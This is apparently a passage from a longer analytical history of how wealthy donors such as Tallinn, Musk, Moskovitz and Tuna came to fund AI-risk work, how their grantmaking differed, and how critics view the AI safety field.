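If Karnofsky had kept his 2012 opinion, the couple would almost certainly not have funded AI work in 2015. Moskovitz came close to saying this when Karnofsky left Open Philanthropy. He wrote that without Karnofsky their giving would have looked very different, particularly on farm animals and AI, which other advisers "likely wouldn't have mentioned". If somebody had found a flaw in Bostrom's reasoning in 2015, the couple would have learned of it mainly through Karnofsky.

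So in 2015 Moskovitz and Tuna delegated the judgment about AI risk, and they became convinced of the risk themselves later. They had already been persuaded to accept Open Philanthropy's method of comparing causes, even when it led to a strange choice, but that was a belief about how to choose causes rather than about AI.

Moskovitz has defended this kind of reliance in another setting. After FTX collapsed, some effective altruists proposed that their community should vote on how to spend donors' money. Moskovitz consulted Justin Rosenstein, his co-founder at Asana, who had since started an organisation that studied democratic governance. Rosenstein thought there was no good way to decide who could vote, and Moskovitz gave up on the idea. When commenters told Moskovitz that his research was far too shallow, he agreed. But he had worked closely with Rosenstein for nearly two decades and had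 seen him judge many other problems, so he treated Rosenstein's opinion as strong evidence.

The case for doing the same with AI is partly practical. Ted Miguel, an economist at Berkeley, told O'Neil that it was really hard to develop expertise in areas as far apart as asteroids, criminal justice and global health. A donor who insists on understanding each cause personally will fund few causes, and probably familiar ones. If Moskovitz and Tuna had waited until they felt the danger of AI themselves, they might have begun funding the field around 2020 instead of 2015, when a small grant could still make a large difference. Tuna told Stanford PACS that she regrets how slowly they acted on lead poisoning, which they identified as a possible cause in 2019 but put off, partly to collect more data.

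Relying on Karnofsky was riskier than relying on Rosenstein, who had studied the subject on which Moskovitz consulted him. The couple had come to trust Karnofsky because of his work on malaria charities and his example of iodised salt, where researchers can run trials and count the results. They then relied on him about a technology that didn't exist yet. Good judgement probably carries over to such a subject to some degree, but nobody knew how far, and Karnofsky had spent years warning that people reason badly about things they can't test.

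Karnofsky was relying in turn on his three young technical advisers. If they had been badly wrong, he could have passed their mistake on to Moskovitz and Tuna, who were not in a good position to catch it. An outsider who saw a billionaire couple and a careful charity evaluator backing work on AI risk might have counted these as separate endorsements, though most of the technical judgement came from the same few people.

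Moskovitz eventually stopped deferring to Open Philanthropy on the less conventional causes it kept adding, such as insect welfare. "I deferred for a really long time, until it became too much," he wrote. The sums were small, but he felt responsible for each new area and found this tiring when he wasn't convinced. In June 2024 Good Ventures announced that it was leaving a handful of these areas, which together made up less than 5 per cent of its yearly giving, and planned no new causes for the time being.

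It didn't drop any programme entirely, and it kept funding work on AI risk. By then Moskovitz had his own views on the subject. He expected very powerful AI soon, and he told Stratechery that he sometimes disagreed with Open Philanthropy's programme officers but had no time to argue his side. In 2025 he stopped running Asana, partly to make time for those arguments.

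## Did the way each funder was persuaded shape what was funded?

By 2016 all three funders were paying for work on AI risk, but they funded different kinds of people. Tallinn spread small sums among groups that few outsiders had heard of. Musk had funded professors' research and then helped start an AI laboratory five months after the Future of Life Institute announced the grant winners. Open Philanthropy was hiring staff and looking for academics.

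| Funder | Early giving on AI | Main channel later | Latest total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jaan Tallinn | Small gifts to 11 organisations by 2018 | Survival and Flourishing Fund, from 2019 | $51 million of grants in 2024 |
| Elon Musk | $10 million promised in 2015 | OpenAI (2015), then xAI (2023) | No comparable figure |
| Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna | $1.2 million in 2015, $30 million for OpenAI in 2017 | Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving | More than $5 billion by 2026, for all causes |

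Much of the record fits the idea that each funder backed the kind of people who had persuaded him. But if that were the full explanation, Tallinn would be MIRI's largest donor, and he isn't.

### Tallinn's many small bets

Tallinn had judged Yudkowsky by his arguments and ignored his lack of credentials, and he chose whom to fund in much the same way. He gave a little seed money to bright people who wanted to reduce the risk of extinction, and gave more to those who were still around later and getting things done. By 2018 he had given Bostrom's institute at Oxford more than $310,000, according to Popular Science. Some of the researchers he supported wanted to confine a superintelligence, some wanted to teach it human values, and a few wanted to build an off switch that it wouldn't resist. He hoped one of these approaches would work.

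This also fits the way he debugs arguments. As more people joined the field, he heard more accounts of how AI might go wrong in which he could find no flaw. A donor who was sure of one account would have concentrated his money on it.

Around 2017 Tallinn decided to give much more. He thought the human economy might well not survive human-level AI, in which case any money he had saved would be worthless. In 2019 a Berkeley charity that he funded gave about $2 million to start the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which collects applications and has outside assessors recommend grants to donors. Andrew Critch, a mathematician who had once worked at MIRI, set up the fund with Tallinn's support.

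The fund's method, the S-process, lets a donor have several advisers direct his money without requiring them to agree. Each adviser, called a recommender, estimates how much good an applicant would do with its first dollar, the most money it could use, and how quickly the benefit of each extra dollar falls between those points. Tallinn similarly estimates how useful it would be to let each recommender direct more of his money. Software then simulates many ways of delegating the budget, and Tallinn can adjust the result.

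Suppose, with invented numbers, that three recommenders each direct $100,000. One scores applicant A at 10 and the other two score it at 0, while all three score applicant B at 6. If the fund averaged the scores, B would beat A by 6 to 3.3, and if B could use all $300,000, A would get nothing. If each recommender spends a separate share, A gets $100,000 from the recommender who scored it at 10, and B gets the rest. Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024) confirms that this is intentional and that the process generally favours applicants that at least one recommender is excited about, so the results don't represent the group's average opinion.

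This would likely appeal to Tallinn, who backed Yudkowsky even though a vote among AI professors in 2009 would surely have gone against him. But the fund also uses averages. A simulated recommender that gives everyone's estimates equal weight directed $3.58 million of the $34.33 million in Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025).

The Survival and Flourishing Fund's giving has grown greatly. Its *SFF Grant & Application Announcements* puts the first round, in late 2019, at $2.01 million. A copy of its homepage that Longterm Wiki saved in February 2026 gives a total of about $152 million by the end of 2025.

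Tallinn's own reports cover more than the fund. In 2020 he pledged to give, each year for five years, at least 20,000 times that year's lowest price of ether, a cryptocurrency. *Jaan Tallinn's 2021 Philanthropy Overview* (Tallinn, 2022) reports $22 million of grants for 2021, when the pledged minimum was $14.4 million. *Jaan Tallinn's 2024 Philanthropy Overview* (Tallinn, 2025) reports $51 million for 2024, when the minimum was $42 million.

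About $29 million of the fund's 2025 round went to AI and $2.5 million to protection against dangerous diseases, according to *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* (2025). The rest went to other causes, including fertility, longevity and mathematics. For 2026 the fund also announced separate rounds, funded by Tallinn, for animal welfare and for climate change, which he had once passed over.

Some of the newer AI spending resembles the practical tools he had wanted from MIRI in 2011. In 2024 the fund ran a $4.1 million round for devices in computer chips that could enforce limits on how people use the chips. It now advertises a prize of $5 million to $20 million for getting leading AI companies to inspect one another's security, and Tallinn has promised at least $5 million of it.

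### Musk's own laboratory

In December 2015 Musk and Sam Altman, who ran the start-up programme Y Combinator, announced OpenAI with a group of researchers. The two men co-chaired the nonprofit laboratory, which aimed to build advanced AI for everyone's benefit. Its backers said they had pledged $1 billion, though OpenAI later said Musk had given less than $45 million.

Musk argued at the time that the best defence against the misuse of AI was to give it to as many people as possible, so that nobody could use it to dominate the rest. This is a sensible response to his quarrel with Larry Page, because it would stop Google from controlling the technology alone, but a poor response to the danger described in *Superintelligence*. Sharing the design of a machine that would turn the planet into paperclips does not make the machine any safer, and it makes it more likely that somebody careless will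 switch it on.

Musk's decision to fund OpenAI is easier to explain by Hassabis's warning and Page's indifference than by Bostrom's book. Musk had learned about AI risk from people who were building AI or might end up in charge of it, and he wanted a laboratory run by people he trusted more. The research grants were Tegmark's idea, and he had to persuade Musk to fund them.

But Musk had made the same move from philanthropy to founding an organisation before he worried about AI. In 2001 he planned to pay for a small greenhouse on Mars, hoping to revive public interest in space. He found that rockets cost too much, and in 2002 he founded SpaceX to build his own. Perhaps he would have started an AI laboratory whoever had warned him.

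### Professors, then OpenAI

Karnofsky changed his mind about AI partly because Stuart Russell and other respected researchers took the problem seriously. In August 2016 Open Philanthropy recommended about $5.6 million for a new centre at Berkeley that Russell would lead. Grants to researchers at Stanford and Montreal followed in 2017. These grants paid leading researchers to do technical work, as Karnofsky had wanted.

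The $30 million grant to OpenAI in March 2017 was much larger. It paid $10 million a year for three years, and Karnofsky joined OpenAI's board. Open Philanthropy said it expected most of the benefit to come from the partnership rather than from what OpenAI did with the money. It hoped to influence how the lab handled safety.

Personal trust had a lot to do with this grant. Dario Amodei, one of the advisers who had helped change Karnofsky's mind, now worked at OpenAI. So did Paul Christiano, another of Open Philanthropy's technical advisers. Both men lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. Open Philanthropy disclosed these connections when it announced the grant.

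A funder with the same goals but without Karnofsky's friendships might have made the same choice, though. Few leading laboratories were likely to offer a charitable funder a board seat for $10 million a year. Google already owned DeepMind and didn't need the money. The friendships probably made Karnofsky more confident that OpenAI would listen, and it is hard to say whether he would have paid so much without them.

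Open Philanthropy continued to hire specialists to choose grants. Its *Our progress in 2024 and plans for 2025* (2025) describes the organization's first decade as a time of learning and building a team that could spend billions of dollars from Good Ventures. In the Stanford PACS interview, Tuna listed three aims for Open Philanthropy's current AI work: finding out what the most advanced systems can do, developing safeguards, and training people for jobs in safety and government. Moskovitz was less positive about the results, telling Stratechery that most of what they had actually done, apparently meaning their work on regulation, had got nowhere.

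### Who paid for MIRI?

MIRI is a useful test because the funders judged it so differently. Tallinn had defended it to Karnofsky, who thought its research might do harm. Musk took some of its ideas from Bostrom but seems to have had little to do with it. Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Top Contributors*, which it last updated on 30 April 2026, credits the main donors with these totals:

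| Contributor | Total |
|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy | $15.9 million |
| Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of Ethereum | $5.4 million |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $3.4 million |
| Jaan Tallinn | $1.6 million |
| Thiel Foundation | $1.6 million |
| Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative | $1.1 million |
| Future of Life Institute | $0.4 million |

Open Philanthropy, the critic's organisation, therefore gave nearly ten times as much as Tallinn, the believer, gave in his own name. Tallinn's listed total understates his part, because he was also the main donor behind the Survival and Flourishing Fund and supported the Berkeley charity. If all the money from both had been his, his total would be about $6.1 million, still well under half of Open Philanthropy's. The totals for current supporters may also include matching funds, which other people gave because of a donor's offer, so they may not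 show exactly what each donor gave.

Musk isn't named on MIRI's list of donors, but he may still have given, because MIRI names only donors who want recognition. MIRI won one of the Future of Life Institute's 2015 grants, so some of the money it received from the institute probably came from Musk originally.

Open Philanthropy's early grants were cautious. In 2016 it recommended $500,000 for MIRI, less than a tenth of what Russell's centre received, and published strong reservations about MIRI's research. In 2017 it raised this to $3.75 million over three years, partly because a machine learning researcher whom its advisers respected had written a very positive review of one MIRI paper. That was the sort of endorsement Karnofsky had asked for in 2012. For the 2019 and 2020 grants, Open Philanthropy let a committee of people active in effective altruism decide the amounts.

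Wealth also matters. The $15.9 million MIRI received from Moskovitz and Tuna is about 0.3 per cent of the more than $5 billion they have given away. The $3.4 million it received from the Survival and Flourishing Fund is about 2 per cent of what that fund had distributed by the end of 2025. The comparison exaggerates Tallinn's relative support a little, because the couple's total includes grants for malaria nets and farm animals. Still, it suggests that a very rich sceptic can easily give more than a less rich enthusiast.

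MIRI isn't a favourite even in Tallinn's own process. The fund recommended only $54,000 for it in 2024. In 2025 the figure rose to $1,607,000, but $1,561,000 of that came from the three recommenders in the Freedom Track, a panel concerned with concentrations of power. The six people on the main panel recommended $46,000, and the simulated average recommender's allocation was zero. Two of the six, Malo Bourgon and Nate Soares, ran MIRI and presumably had no say over its grant.

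Tallinn's early trust in Yudkowsky hasn't given MIRI a secure income from his later giving, because other people now do most of the judging. MIRI could collect $1,392,000 of the 2025 award only if other donors gave too. The 2026 list has no grant for MIRI's general work, though it includes two projects whose money goes through MIRI.

### Investing in the danger

Tallinn, like Musk, bought an early stake in DeepMind. Dario and Daniela Amodei later left OpenAI with several colleagues and founded Anthropic. Tallinn led its first funding round, which raised $124 million in 2021, and Moskovitz also invested.

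Critics say that the funders sped up the AI development they feared. Musk helped found OpenAI because he distrusted Google. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI because they disagreed with its direction, and Musk founded xAI in 2023 after breaking with OpenAI. Each time, people who feared a reckless race added another competitor. Altman wrote in 2023 that Yudkowsky might have done more than anyone to accelerate human-level AI, by getting people interested, helping DeepMind find funding and influencing the decision to start OpenAI. Altman may have been teasing, but he was well placed to know about OpenAI.

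The funders can't easily argue that their grants were too small to matter, because they have always said that a small sum can do a great deal when a field is young. Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million over three years, far less than the $1 billion Microsoft invested in 2019. But if $1.2 million in 2015 helped to create a field of safety research, $30 million two years later could have helped to create a leading AI company.

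Tallinn's defence is that his money displaces investors who care less about safety, and that owning a share gives him a voice. These arguments are strongest under different conditions. If the company would have raised the money anyway, he displaced another investor and did little to speed it up, but its founders had less reason to listen to him. If it needed his money, he had more influence but also more responsibility for what it built. In 2023 he signed the Future of Life Institute's open letter asking AI companies to stop training more powerful systems for at least six months, a request that covered Anthropic.

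Musk signed the same letter in the month he registered xAI. He later said he would pause the development of superintelligence if he could, but that a pause didn't seem realistic, so he would try to build it well. This defence has some force if xAI is safer than its rivals, but otherwise it could justify anyone joining the race.

Moskovitz has been the least confident in defending himself. He told Stratechery that he and Tuna were early donors to OpenAI and that he attends Anthropic's board meetings as an observer. He called the worry about creating dangerous abilities a "super real tension" that he hasn't resolved. He said that even research meant only to understand what happens inside an AI could help someone build a stronger one, and compared this to biology, where the same knowledge can lead to a vaccine or a weapon.

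He also argued that people misremember why researchers worried about the release of GPT-2 in 2019. He called it "the starting gun" and said researchers feared it would speed up the race, not that the model would take over the world. Open Philanthropy's three-year grant to OpenAI was still running at the time.

Karnofsky has given the most developed reply, in an interview that the podcaster Robert Wiblin recorded in July 2025. By then he worked at Anthropic and was married to its president, Daniela Amodei, and he told listeners he was not neutral. He thinks many AI companies don't believe in the danger or don't care about it, and he rejects the idea that they all want to slow down and race only because the others do. If Anthropic withdrew, he argues, many of these companies would be delighted and would find it easier to hire people who want to win.

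He took this further and imagined everyone who shared his fears refusing to work anywhere near an AI company. He expected progress to slow slightly, because fewer talented people would be doing the work, but he thought the result would be worse overall. A leading company can develop safety measures and make them cheap enough for its rivals to copy. He compared this to Open Philanthropy's work for farm animals, where a few protesters could get a company to promise cage-free eggs because the change cost it little.

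The analogy works only for measures that barely disrupt a company's business. A food company can change the eggs it buys and keep selling the same meals, but if making AI safe takes an extra year, a company that doesn't believe in the danger has no reason to wait. Karnofsky accepts that the risk can't become low without government rules, and says only that companies can make things better in the meantime.

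His argument is also about whether to leave the race now, while the older charge is about starting it. In 2015 there were fewer competitors, and OpenAI's founders could have spent their money on something other than another laboratory. Perhaps Google or a Chinese company would have reached the same point a year or two later, but there is no way to know. The funders can reasonably say that they gained influence over companies that somebody would have built anyway, but they can't show that this influence was worth possibly speeding up the race.

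### Persuasion, temperament, wealth and date

Wealth explains the size of the gifts better than persuasion does. Tallinn was probably as convinced in 2012 as in 2024, yet he gave far more in 2024, and his pledge rose with the price of ether. Moskovitz and Tuna gave large sums while they had doubts. But wealth doesn't explain why Tallinn chose obscure groups and Karnofsky chose professors, since either could have afforded the other's early grants.

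The date each funder began giving explains the options they had. When Tallinn began, there were only a few groups to support, and no donor could have invested in Anthropic. But all three funders were active between 2015 and 2017, and they chose differently. All three could have funded Russell or started a laboratory, but only Musk started one.

The remaining explanations are persuasion and temperament, which are hard to separate because temperament also affects what persuades someone. Tallinn's habits as a programmer made him willing to listen to an author without credentials, and later to fund applicants without them. Karnofsky wanted outside checks before he believed in AI risk, and again when he chose grants. For Musk, the Mars greenhouse story makes temperament the better explanation.

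The way funders were persuaded most clearly influenced whom they chose to trust. Karnofsky's advisers had changed his mind about AI, and the largest early grant went to OpenAI, where two of Open Philanthropy's advisers worked. If he had reached the same view through other people, such as academics who distrusted OpenAI, it seems unlikely that the same grant would have followed.

These differences have faded as the field has grown. When the Survival and Flourishing Fund invited applications for 2026, it named Tallinn as the only funder and expected to distribute between $14 million and $28 million in the main round. The final total was $63.64 million, and Moskovitz had joined as a funder. The published grants add up to about $34 million from Tallinn and $29 million from Moskovitz, often to the same organisations.

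One of them is PauseAI Global, which campaigns for a halt to the development of more powerful AI. It is due to receive $1,017,000 from Tallinn and $480,000 from Moskovitz. Less than a year before applications closed, Moskovitz had told Stratechery that the people who want a pause are one particular subgroup, and that he had not signed their letter. He may have changed his mind since, or he may have funded a conclusion he didn't share because he trusted the people who had reached it, as he did with Karnofsky in 2015.

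## What else could explain these changes of mind?

The funders largely explain their changes of mind by pointing to arguments and evidence. In 2025, for example, Moskovitz said he feared AI because of what AI companies had done. But by then he had been funding work on the danger for ten years, at first mainly because he trusted Karnofsky. The funders may be right about their reasons, but other causes could have produced much the same behaviour. AI was improving, some of the funders were making new friends, several had always liked grand stories about technology, and some stood to gain money or standing.

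### How close the sources are to the events

The best evidence comes from documents that people wrote before they knew how things would turn out, because hindsight can't have shaped them.

| Distance from the events | Sources | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Days or weeks | Tallinn's first email to Yudkowsky; the notes and transcript of Karnofsky's 2011 conversations | Participants corrected the notes and edited the transcript |
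| Months | Karnofsky's 2012 post; GiveWell's 2014 interviews; Musk on CNBC in June 2014; the 2015 grant record | Most had an audience to convince |
| One to four years | Karnofsky's 2016 account; Tegmark's 2017 book | The writers knew the outcome |
| Up to 17 years | Later interviews and testimony by Tallinn, Musk, Moskovitz and Tuna | Faded memories and reputations to protect |

Karnofsky's case is by far the best documented. Moskovitz and Tuna's is the worst documented, because their reasons for approving the first grant come from interviews they gave a decade later. Histories of the period can also contain errors. *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, a scholarly chapter on these donors by Campos and Schiff, dates *Superintelligence* to 2013, a year too early. That date would put the book before Karnofsky's interviews with computer scientists instead of after them.

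Even the early documents probably make argument look more important than it was. Karnofsky and Tallinn published thousands of words on whether an AI could resemble Google Maps, but people rarely publish their private conversations with housemates.

### Did progress in AI persuade them?

Progress in AI is the best explanation for Moskovitz and Tuna, and both cite it themselves. It only partly explains Karnofsky's change of mind. In his 2016 account for Open Philanthropy, he listed the rise of deep learning and reinforcement learning among the secondary causes, much less important than the silence of the experts. He had already guessed in June 2014 that researchers were neglecting the problem, months before his advisers explained the new methods to him in long conversations.

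Progress in AI may have affected Karnofsky indirectly, though. He was struck by how seriously AI researchers took Bostrom's book, and they would probably have been less interested in it if their programs had still been failing at simple tasks. He could have seen expert opinion change without realizing that better AI was behind it.

Progress in AI can't explain why Tallinn accepted the case in 2009, before deep learning took off. It also doesn't explain Musk's change of mind in 2012 well, because DeepMind had not yet publicly shown its Atari-playing program. Most AI researchers also saw the progress sooner and more clearly than any of the funders, and for years most of them weren't worried. People seem to need some prior idea of the danger before progress in AI worries them.

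### Friends and housemates

Karnofsky expected readers to wonder whether he had changed his mind because his friends had changed. He answered that this was a factor, "though a relatively minor one". He lived with Nick Beckstead, who had come to Open Philanthropy from Bostrom's institute and knew the effective altruists far better than Karnofsky did. Karnofsky heard some of their views through him. His other housemates mostly sympathised with the movement but weren't closely tied to it. He said he rarely socialised with other effective altruists but met plenty at work, since some of his employees identified with the movement.

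The best evidence on his side is that he knew these people for years without being persuaded. If friendly company were enough, he should have changed his mind much sooner. He had known Michael Vassar and Carl Shulman since 2007, spent his own time getting to know their circle in New York, and attended the Singularity Summit in 2011, but he still published his critique in 2012.

But his answer is only about effective altruists. The friends who taught him most about AI were machine learning researchers, including Dario Amodei, who was his housemate by early 2017. Any estimate of how much friendship influenced Karnofsky should include them too.

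Alexander Berger's reaction offers a rough comparison. He and Karnofsky had the same three interviews with computer scientists in 2014, but Berger was inclined to defer to the field and Karnofsky was not. Karnofsky also had his friends' reports about their colleagues, which may well have made the difference. Perhaps his friends told him something true that researchers would not say to a stranger, or perhaps they made an odd opinion feel normal. We can't tell which from the published record, because Karnofsky would have written the same note in June 2014 either way.

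Karnofsky once expected learning more to bring him closer to the conventional wisdom of successful people. Instead, he moved towards the views of the effective altruists and concluded that they had thought harder about these subjects. One would also expect this change in someone who had started spending time with different people.

Friendship explains much more about Tuna's change of mind than about Tallinn's. Tuna says she trusted the colleagues closest to the technology, while Tallinn agreed with Yudkowsky by email before they met.

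### Taste, money and status

The funders may simply have liked big stories about technology. Musk wanted to settle Mars, an essay about the end of human civilisation caught Tallinn's interest, and Karnofsky found superintelligence fun to discuss. Campos and Schiff trace the field's early culture to transhumanism, a movement that welcomes a "post-human" future.

A taste like this probably affects who keeps reading. But Karnofsky had been fascinated by the subject since 2007, so his fascination can't by itself explain why he rejected the case in 2012 and accepted it in 2015. He also distrusted his own enjoyment of the subject. Moskovitz at first dismissed AI risk because it sounded like science fiction, and Tuna, who cared most about global health, still came to worry about AI.

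Commercial interest could have affected the funders' judgement, since they invested in AI companies, but this explanation fits the order of events poorly. Tallinn made his first donation before DeepMind existed. Moskovitz already owned part of Vicarious while he was dismissing the danger, so if the investment influenced him, it made him less worried. Musk is the most likely case, because he wanted a laboratory that could compete with Google's. But in 2014 he was also asking for regulation, which an investor in AI companies would normally rather avoid.

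A desire for status is harder to rule out, because funders might act when respected people speak up either out of deference or to win their respect. Tallinn can't have gained much prestige from the Singularity Institute in 2009, since he was lending it his reputation. By 2015 a donor could attend meetings with DeepMind's founders and famous AI professors, and Musk made his gift at one. Karnofsky's June 2014 note is slight evidence against a status motive in his case, because he wrote it before *Superintelligence* made the subject respectable.

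### The readers who gave nothing

These comparisons are all flawed because they include only people who ended up giving. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 400 rich people read Yudkowsky and two become donors, while ten others hear a warning from someone building AI and two become donors. A historian who studied only those four donors would think the routes worked equally well, although the warning was forty times as effective per person.

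Nobody knows how many rich readers there were, but the few available figures suggest that persuasion usually failed. Even if five of the thousand or so billionaires Tallinn spoke to gave because of him, his success rate would be only 0.5 per cent, although many of them had reason to respect him. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute says that 4,813 contributors have supported it over its history, but only six of those it names publicly have given more than $1 million in total.

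Most of the rich people who heard the case and gave nothing left no explanation. Peter Thiel is a more useful comparison because he gave early and generously, then turned against the cause, and has spoken publicly about it at several stages.

### Why did Thiel turn away?

Thiel's support began with a fundraising challenge that ran from December 2005 to February 2006. According to Timelines, he matched donations to the Singularity Institute up to $100,000. In about 2010 he gave $250,000, between a third and a half of the Institute's income that year, according to Karnofsky's notes from a February 2011 conversation with its staff. The staff named Thiel and Tallinn as their two biggest endorsers, so anyone writing this history then would have counted Thiel as a success. His foundation's gifts total $1,627,000, within $5,000 of Tallinn's total. But the Institute now lists the foundation as a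 past contributor, meaning the foundation has given less than $500 in the last five years.

He explained his reasons at the Institute's second Singularity Summit in 2007, in an interview for Reason's *'Technology Is at the Center'*. He called the Institute "a group of really smart people working on an important problem". He looked for worthwhile projects that would take 20 to 40 years, which was too long for companies, and that were too unconventional for governments or universities. He also gave research on extending human life as an example. He declined to put a probability on superhuman intelligence, but compared it to the communist revolution, which people in 1900 would have done well to worry about even though nobody could have given it a probability.

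Thiel accepted much of the Institute's case, but he also said that the best course for technology was to "hit the accelerator really hard". He dismissed the computer scientist Bill Joy's proposal to give up the most dangerous technologies, arguing that only a totalitarian world state could enforce it and that worse people would otherwise build them. He traced his libertarian politics partly to the totalitarian disasters of the twentieth century. He still supported the Institute, which planned to build a Friendly AI itself.

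Some years later, in a lecture transcribed in *What Peter Thiel thinks about AI risk*, an audience member asked Thiel whether he was as afraid of AI as Musk was. Thiel compared AI's arrival to aliens landing, when people would first ask whether the aliens were friendly. He said AI was probably the one worrying area of technology, because nobody had any idea how to make it friendly. But he worried less than Musk because he thought it was unlikely to arrive soon. As DeepMind's first investor, Thiel had seen the company's work from much the same position as Musk and drawn a calmer conclusion.

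The blog post *Peter Thiel's second thoughts about funding Eliezer Yudkowsky and friends* (2023) transcribes Thiel's account of the break, which he gave in a talk to the Oxford Union. He said that when he met the Institute's people again in 2015, they no longer seemed to be pushing AI forward as fast, and the project had turned into an escapist "Burning Man camp". He thought they had gone from transhumanists to Luddites. He felt that Yudkowsky had confirmed this in a 2022 post, which said that humanity was not going to solve the alignment problem and should try to die with more dignity.

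Thiel was remembering events from eight years earlier, but the 2007 interview supports his description of what he originally wanted. His complaint is also partly accurate. Campos and Schiff date the Institute's concern with extinction to 2005, so it was already worried about AI when Thiel began giving. But at that time its staff hoped to build a safe AI before anyone else built a dangerous one, whereas Yudkowsky later campaigned to stop the development of advanced AI.

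Thiel doesn't seem to have found a flaw in the argument about danger. In August 2024 he told the podcaster Joe Rogan that he disliked the effective altruists, yet "this time around they are winning the arguments", according to the transcript in *Thiel on AI & Racing with China* (2024). He also distrusted Silicon Valley's promises about AI. He said that if the industry's most positive story ended with humans going to the glue factory like old horses, he would probably want to become a Luddite. But he rejected the remedy, global control of computing power, because he thought it sounded even worse.

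He put this much more strongly the following year, in lectures in San Francisco, when he said that the modern Antichrist would be a Luddite who wanted to stop all science, "someone like Greta or Eliezer", as The Week's *Religion* quotes him. He meant Greta Thunberg, the climate activist, and Yudkowsky, whose salary he had once helped to pay.

Thiel's politics explain the break better than commercial interest does. Commercial interest could explain some of it, since he has backed several AI companies and regulation might cost him money, but he was already calling for acceleration in 2007, three years before DeepMind existed. A donor could accept the Institute's original five claims without opposing the building of AI, so Thiel could accept most of them and still leave when its leaders decided that nobody should build it. Tallinn, who had given the Institute almost exactly the same amount in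 his own name, signed a letter calling for a pause. Their different choices had little to do with who had understood the argument.

### How the cases connect

People and ideas passed between the three successful cases at almost every stage, so the cases are weaker evidence than they would be if several very different rich people had each examined AI risk alone.

| From | To | What passed between them | Best evidence |
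|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky | Tallinn | The argument itself | Tallinn's email from the time |
| Yudkowsky | Hassabis, then Musk | An introduction to Thiel, whose firm held the conference where Hassabis met Musk | Later reporting |
| Yudkowsky and his colleagues | Bostrom, then Musk and Karnofsky | Ideas that *Superintelligence* presented to a wider public | Citations in the book |
| Tallinn | Future of Life Institute | Up to $100,000 a year and introductions | Tegmark's book |
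| Future of Life Institute | Musk | The idea of research grants and a conference of possible recipients | Emails that Tegmark quotes |
| The conference and Musk's gift | Karnofsky | Signs that experts were concerned, and a programme to support | GiveWell's 2015 update and the grant record |
| Karnofsky | Moskovitz and Tuna | A recommendation | The grant record |

Campos and Schiff add that Bostrom had discussed these subjects with members of the Institute on mailing lists for more than a decade. So when Karnofsky found the arguments in Bostrom's book very similar to the Institute's, he was partly reading the same people's ideas again, stated more carefully.

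More of the links involve the Puerto Rico conference than any other event. A speaker on the podcast episode *The Scouts* says it brought together the "AI hopefuls", such as Hassabis and Ilya Sutskever, and people who were worried about AI. Sutskever co-founded OpenAI later that year.

Some of the connections were weak. Nothing suggests, for example, that Hassabis was repeating Yudkowsky's views when he warned Musk. People who knew each other also didn't always agree, and Tallinn failed to persuade Karnofsky in 2011. Still, almost every path in the table begins with Yudkowsky or passes through somebody he had influenced. A mistake in his early reasoning could have reached all three funders, so their agreement is only modest evidence that he was right.

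### A community that its donors sustain?

Some scholars think this pattern describes the whole field. Shazeda Ahmed, who studies technology and society, and colleagues at Princeton made the most detailed version of this criticism in *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024). The paper describes AI safety as an "epistemic community", a group with shared values and its own ways of producing knowledge. It identifies four practices that sustain this community: web forums and career advice, forecasts of AI progress, research papers, and prize competitions.

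These practices reinforce one another. In the paper's opening example, a computer science student joins a club, reads *Superintelligence*, follows the forums and takes a job building language models at a technology company, where she keeps reading safety papers from the forums. Members who move into companies, universities and policy organisations take the community's ideas with them. Ahmed and colleagues emphasise the money that FTX's founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, committed in 2022. They also argue that anyone assessing the community's claims needs to understand the culture that produced them.

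Karnofsky's 2016 account contains strong evidence for this view. He wrote that one of the best things a philanthropist can do is give open-ended support to people who deeply share his values and help their communities grow. He had therefore begun looking for grants that would expand effective altruism, and he put Beckstead, his housemate, in charge. So a community helped persuade a funder, who then paid for the community to grow. Campos and Schiff report that Open Philanthropy had made $330 million in grants to the field by 2023. A later donor who found hundreds of intelligent people worried about AI might have given their number too much weight, since earlier donors had paid for many of them to study the subject.

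*Introduction for the special issue of “Ideologies of AI”* (Burrell and Metcalf, 2024), which opens the journal issue containing Ahmed's paper, argues more broadly that the wealth and ideology of "a small cohort of industrialists" appear to limit what people can say in mainstream computer science publications. That may be true of the industry today, but it fits the years before 2015 badly. Computer scientists then avoided the subject of AI risk for fear of seeming unserious, and its donors had little influence over what journals published.

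The same timing limits how much Ahmed's account can explain. When Tallinn was persuaded, the Singularity Institute was spending about as much as a small shop and there was no consensus, so he can't have been convinced by an apparent consensus that donors' money had produced. The cycle better explains how the field grew after the first funders arrived than why they came.

Ahmed has also appeared on a podcast episode, *AI Safety's Spiral of Urgency*, whose hosts introduce the field as "propped up by its own spiral of reproduced urgency" and rooted largely in American hostility to China. These funders barely mentioned China in the reasons they gave between 2009 and 2016. Musk was worried about Google. Thiel did bring up the Chinese military in 2007, but as an argument against slowing down.

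One could reply that the critics define the field too narrowly. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) consider a simple definition on which any research aimed at preventing or reducing harm from AI counts as AI safety. On that definition, somebody working on biased hiring software belongs to the field as much as somebody at MIRI, and the community that Ahmed describes is only part of it. In *Views on AI aren't binary*, Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2023) similarly argue that the supposed split between alignment and AI ethics, which deals with present harms, is a caricature that hides what the two sides share. These are fair points about labels, but they don't answer the concern about money, because Tallinn and Open Philanthropy were mostly paying for work on extreme risks.

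The field's isolation also had an innocent cause. Campos and Schiff point out that early funders had no university courses, credentials or proven researchers to choose from, so they had to back people without the usual signs of ability. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* acknowledges that researchers avoided some of academia's drawbacks by building their own institutions, but suggests that they may also have lost some of its strengths. One example is peer review, which would have given a funder like Karnofsky criticism from outside his own circle.

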